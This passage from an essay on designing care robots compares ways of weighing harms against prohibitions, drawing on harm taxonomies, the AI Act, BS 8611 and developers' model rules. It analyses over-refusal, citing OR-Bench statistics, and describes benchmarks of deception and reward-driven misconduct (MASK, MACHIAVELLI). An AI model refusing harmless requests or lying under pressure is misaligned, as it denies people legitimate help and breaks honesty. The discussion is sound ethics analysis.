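A machine still can't choose between two acts until its designers assign weights to the entries in the catalogue. Suppose distress has a weight of 1 and loss of dignity a weight of 2. The visitor's insult causes 4 units of distress and 1 of lost dignity, so it scores 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6, as before. The errand causes the visitor 2 units of distress, and the lie counts as 1 unit of deception with a weight of w. The robot lies if 2 + w is less than 6, so it lies whenever w is below 4.

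This is clearer than a single score, because anyone who objects to the lie can see which number to dispute. But if the categories overlap, the same harm can be counted twice. Suppose the designers set w at 5, so that the lie scores 7 and the robot keeps quiet. A colleague then splits loss of dignity into two entries, dignity and reputation, each with a weight of 2. The insult now scores 8, so the robot lies, although nobody in the flat is worse off than before.

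Published catalogues divide harm very differently. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, use nine types. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) lists more than 66 and also classifies victims, including institutions, non-human life and abstract norms. According to the paper, ethical theories differ over which victims matter most. Virtue ethics gives extra weight to marginalised people and cultural expression, while pragmatism emphasises essential services and organisations. Designers who use a longer list therefore still choose a moral theory when they set the weights.

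Kennedy and Vargas Campos, in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, object that such lists are still too general for people in a particular sector to apply directly. A care home's engineers can't learn from an entry for "dignitary harm" that the bathroom door should be closed. Menon, Rainer and colleagues (2024), in *EHAZOP*, start instead from one assistive robot for the home and adapt methods from safety engineering to look for its ethical hazards, including the compromise of human dignity.

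The most serious problem with a catalogue is that it gives no weight to harms the designers leave out. The harms that Hutler and colleagues list by name don't include deception or trespass. If the robot used that list unchanged, w would be zero, the lie would score 2, and the undiscovered visit to the neighbour's flat would score zero. A person who finds a gap in a list of rules may still hesitate, but a program that minimises a weighted total will use the gap whenever doing so lowers the total even slightly. Designers can limit the danger by having the robot ask a human before it does anything the catalogue doesn't cover to a person, a home or a record.

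### Adding small harms together

Suppose a manufacturer has robots in 10,000 homes and is considering an update that makes them check each remark before speaking. The update would prevent 2,000 mild insults a year, each counted as 1 point of harm. But it would also delay the robots' warnings about wet floors, causing one resident a year to break a hip, which counts as 1,000 points. The prevented insults total 2,000 points, so the update is better under both the single score and the catalogue. Yet few people would let someone break a hip to spare 2,000 strangers a moment's annoyance.

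Beckers's *Quantifying Harm* concludes that the obvious method, adding up each person's expected harm, can give inappropriate answers. Leben's Leximin rule avoids the one in this case because it puts the worst loss first. Hutler and colleagues hold that a robot may not harm one person to protect the interests of many. That would rule out the update if slowing a warning counts as harming the resident. On their view it seems to, because they hold that a robot causes harm by failing at its task.

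A better method is for the designers to add up the harms within each person's life first, and then ignore anyone whose total is less than, say, a tenth of the largest loss at stake. Insults to one person can accumulate into something serious, while insults spread across 2,000 people leave nobody badly off. The 2,000 people with 1 point each would therefore drop out of the comparison with the broken hip. A woman whom the robot insulted every day for a year, at 3 points a time, would have a total of 1,095 and would count in full. The tenth is arbitrary, but any similar figure would give the same answer here.

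### Weighing harms and excluding wrongs

Diberardino and colleagues recommend separating harms from wrongs, which also gives designers an order of priority. They would have designers avoid wrongful harms first, then reduce other systematic and foreseeable harms. If designers can reasonably expect a system to wrong people, they should not build it.

One of their examples shows why measuring harm isn't enough. A company's hiring program rejects a qualified applicant because she belongs to a protected group. She has a better offer elsewhere, dislikes the company, and would have turned it down anyway. The program has wronged her without setting back any of her interests. An audit that looked only for people who ended up worse off would miss her, although the same program will damage the next applicant's career.

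Another example from Diberardino and colleagues is less convincing. A hospital system's program used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were, and so gave Black patients less extra help than they needed. They argue that the program also wronged the white patients, who benefited from it, because their treatment was unjust too. It is unclear which duty to the white patients anyone broke. If "wrong" covers everyone involved in an unjust scheme, designers can't use it to identify who has a complaint.

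Diberardino and colleagues follow Feinberg in defining a wrong as a "morally indefensible" act or omission. A robot can't apply that definition, for the same reason it can't apply a ban on "wrongful setbacks". Its designers therefore have to decide in advance what is indefensible and give it narrower prohibitions, such as "do not state what you believe to be false" and "do not enter a home without permission".

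Hutler and colleagues offer a possible source for these prohibitions. Under their Partnership Principle, people may not give a task to an autonomous robot unless they reasonably believe it will meet the obligations they have themselves. A nurse who may not read a patient's diary may not send a robot to read it. The principle helps less with the rude visitor, because many kind carers would tell him the story about the tow truck with a clear conscience. Designers need another reason to forbid the robot from telling it, such as the effect on trust if every copy of a robot tells such lies.

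With a constraint against lying, the robot rules out the story about the tow truck before it compares its options. Suppose that after the visitor calls the woman senile, the robot can also speak up for her, which would reduce her distress by a point. Silence scores 6 and speaking up scores 5, so the robot speaks up, but this doesn't prevent the insult.

| Design | Silence | Lie | What the robot does |
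|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, with no risk of discovery | 6 | 2 | Lies |
| Single score, but the robot answers only for its own acts | 0 | 2 | Keeps quiet |
| Catalogue without deception | 6 | 2 | Lies |
| Catalogue with a weight of 5 for deception | 6 | 7 | Keeps quiet |
| The same catalogue, with reputation as a separate entry | 8 | 7 | Lies |
| Split design with a constraint against lying | 6 | Excluded | Speaks up after the insult |

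Under the split design, the robot still uses the figures to choose between silence and speaking up, but it can't lie whatever the figures are, which is also the main objection to the design. If the visitor is a violent man who has come to beat the woman, and the harm is 600 instead of 6, the constraint still rules out the lie, and the robot is in the position of Kant's honest householder.

### When constraints conflict

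A critic can therefore argue that any constraint on this subject needs exceptions to be credible, and that designers who make exceptions are weighing harms again. Constraints can also conflict. If the robot must never lie and must never allow anyone to insult the woman, then, much like Asimov's Herbie, it has no permissible action when only a lie would stop the visitor from insulting her.

One reply is to write constraints as limits on the robot's own acts. "Do not insult her" and "do not lie" never conflict, because the robot can obey both by saying nothing. Anthropic uses this reasoning in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. The constitution absolutely prohibits a short list of acts, such as helping to make weapons that could cause mass casualties. Anthropic explains that the model can always obey all of these prohibitions at once by refusing to act, but adds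 that refusing may still be wrong for other reasons.

The reply works better for a program that answers questions than for a robot with arms. Suppose the robot is lifting the woman out of the bath when she tells it to let go. She will fall if it lets go at once, but holding on means touching her against her will, so the robot no longer has the option of doing nothing. Most people would take her to mean that it should put her down safely and then let go. The designers can write that reading into the rule, but they can do this only for conflicts they have thought of.

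Another reply is to give a constraint a threshold. The robot might be allowed to lie only to prevent a harm of more than 500 points to a single person. It would then lie to the violent man and not to the rude one, and no number of insults to different people would justify a lie. But the robot would treat harms of 499 and 501 points quite differently, even though it may not be able to tell them apart. A threshold also gives people a reason to deceive the robot. Someone who wanted it to lie to the woman's doctor could invent an emergency.

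Designers can reduce both problems by requiring evidence of the danger and, where there is time, a human's decision. Hutler and colleagues likewise want robots to recognise when they should hand a decision to a person. A constraint with a high threshold still differs from a weight. A weight of 4 is overridden by any 5 points on the other side, whereas a robot under the constraint refuses in all ordinary cases and has to justify the rare exception.

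### Too many refusals

A broad definition of harm can make a machine useless as well as dishonest. Suppose the woman receives 100 letters a year, and hearing each one gives her 3 points of benefit. Four of them contain something hurtful, and hearing each of those also does her 10 points of harm. Reading all the letters aloud gives her 300 points of benefit and 40 of harm. A robot that only minimises harm ignores the benefit and refuses to read her post, because not reading it does 0 points of harm.

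Language models make this mistake when they refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing moths in a wardrobe. In *OR-Bench* (2025), Cui, Chiang and colleagues tested 32 models on such prompts and found that models that refused more toxic requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The tested models are now old, and the researchers chose prompts likely to cause mistakes. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 refused well under 1 per cent of a set of plainly harmless requests. So the problem lies mostly with innocent requests that contain a word such as "kill" or "stupid".

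If a machine that weighs harms refuses too often, the natural remedy is to make it count what is lost by refusing. A constraint needs more precise wording instead, because a vague prohibition causes refusals however useful the answer would be. A robot told never to say anything demeaning might refuse to read out the unkind letter, even if the woman insists. If the rule is that it must not demean her against her wishes, it can read her the letter, and it can also write the insulting birthday speech she wants for an old friend who enjoys that kind of joke.

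### Labelled examples

A robot can obey a prohibition only if it recognises the forbidden act. *Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (Pan, Chan and colleagues, 2023), an early test of this, introduced the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, a set of 134 text adventures in which a program chooses what its character does. The researchers used a language model to label the scenes for many kinds of misconduct, including deception, trespassing, stealing, spying and physical harm. Programs trained only to earn points tended to behave badly, but the researchers could reduce the misconduct, for instance by instructing a language model to act morally.

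The benchmark gives trespass and deception separate labels, so it can record a violation that damages nobody. This suits the split design better than a single label for harm would. But the scenes are fiction, and a program may lie in an adventure story because characters in such stories do. The labels also come from a model trained on human writing, so they may reproduce people's habit of seeing wrongdoing in whatever they dislike.

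Later researchers have often tested one violation at a time. The *MASK* benchmark (2025), by Ren and colleagues, separates honesty from accuracy by comparing a model's answers under pressure with its answers when nothing is at stake, so an honest mistake doesn't count as a lie. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which suggests that designers can't expect a system to acquire a rule against lying just by becoming more knowledgeable.

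### Standards, laws and developers' rules

Standards bodies and legislators have already sorted some of these violations for their own purposes. The 2016 edition of BS 8611, the British standard on the ethical design of robots, defines ethical harm as "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being", as quoted by Winfield, van Maris and colleagues in *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots*. They report that the standard lists 20 ethical hazards and risks, including deception, loss of trust and infringements of privacy. In its description of the current edition, the British standards body BSI (2023) says that ethical hazards include psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones.

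A hazard, in this vocabulary, is a potential source of harm, so deception counts as a hazard because it may damage people's well-being, not because it is wrong in itself. Winfield and colleagues apply the method to RoboTed, an imaginary talking teddy bear. They rate the risk that a child will believe the bear has feelings for her as medium, and suggest that its software should avoid sentences such as "I like you". Rating risks can also lead to a flat prohibition. They consider the risk that parents will come to rely on the bear to mind their child so great that they recommend removing the function altogether.

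The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Act uses the word "harm" for health, property and the environment but not for rights. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an AI incident in much the same way but calls all four kinds of result harms, including violations of human rights. The same violation may therefore count as a harm under the OECD's definition but as a separate kind of result under the Act.

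The difference is smaller in practice, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) also calls the Act's four results "serious harms". But the separate entry for rights matters for makers of medical devices. They already report injuries under other rules, so the AI Act requires them to report only infringements of rights.

The Commission's draft sets high thresholds. A psychological illness is serious if it impairs a person's significant activities, such as day-to-day functioning. Damage to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the thing for its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. An infringement of rights is reportable only if it significantly interferes with them on a large scale, as when a recruitment system excludes people because of their ethnicity. A robot that visits one flat, or washes one woman in front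 of her visitors, would not qualify.

The Commission explains that without such a filter, authorities would receive reports that require no action. That justifies a narrow definition in a reporting rule, but the definition shouldn't be copied into a robot, because a company that told its machines to avoid only serious incidents would be allowing every small lie and quiet trespass. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the reporting duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the rules on regulated products. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report under a separate scheme, whose template covers serious harm to mental as well as physical health, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out.

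AI developers write documents that come closer to rules of conduct. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to tell even the white lies that many people consider polite, such as praising an unwanted gift. Lying is not on the list of absolute prohibitions, but Anthropic describes the honesty rule as close to one. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec treat honesty and avoiding unwanted abuse as defaults, so a user who asks for a comic insult can have one. The table applies each document's definitions or rules to Leben's five violations.

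| Violation | BS 8611 | AI Act: serious incident | OECD: AI incident | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | Ethical harm if likely to affect psychological well-being | Only if it seriously damages health | Harm if it damages health | The model must not demean users against their wishes | Unwanted abuse forbidden by default |
| Lie | Deception is a hazard | Only through its effects | Only through its effects | Almost never allowed | Forbidden by default |
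| Trespass | Privacy infringement is a hazard | Only through serious damage or large-scale infringement of rights | Harm if it violates protected rights or damages property | Privacy is one value to weigh | Covered partly by rules on privacy |
| Violated consent | Through effects on well-being | Only as a large-scale infringement of rights | Harm if it violates protected rights | Consent is one factor in judging harm | Covered partly by limits on what the system may do unasked |
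| Violated dignity | Through effects on well-being | Only as a large-scale infringement of rights | Harm if it violates protected rights | Users keep basic dignity whatever a business instructs | Covered partly by rules on abuse and hateful content |

The two developers come closest to the split design on lies, which they cover with separate rules instead of adding up effects. They say less about trespass, probably because they wrote mainly for systems that talk. That gap will matter more as these models begin to control robots and act on other people's computers.

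Anthropic also wants Claude to take special responsibility for harm it causes itself, and to be much more reluctant to step in against harms that nobody has asked it to prevent. A care robot that followed these rules would not invent the tow truck, and it would have no general duty to stop the visitor from being rude. If the woman had asked it beforehand to speak up for her when he insults her about her memory, it could do so honestly, carrying out her wishes instead of guessing how much an insult hurts.
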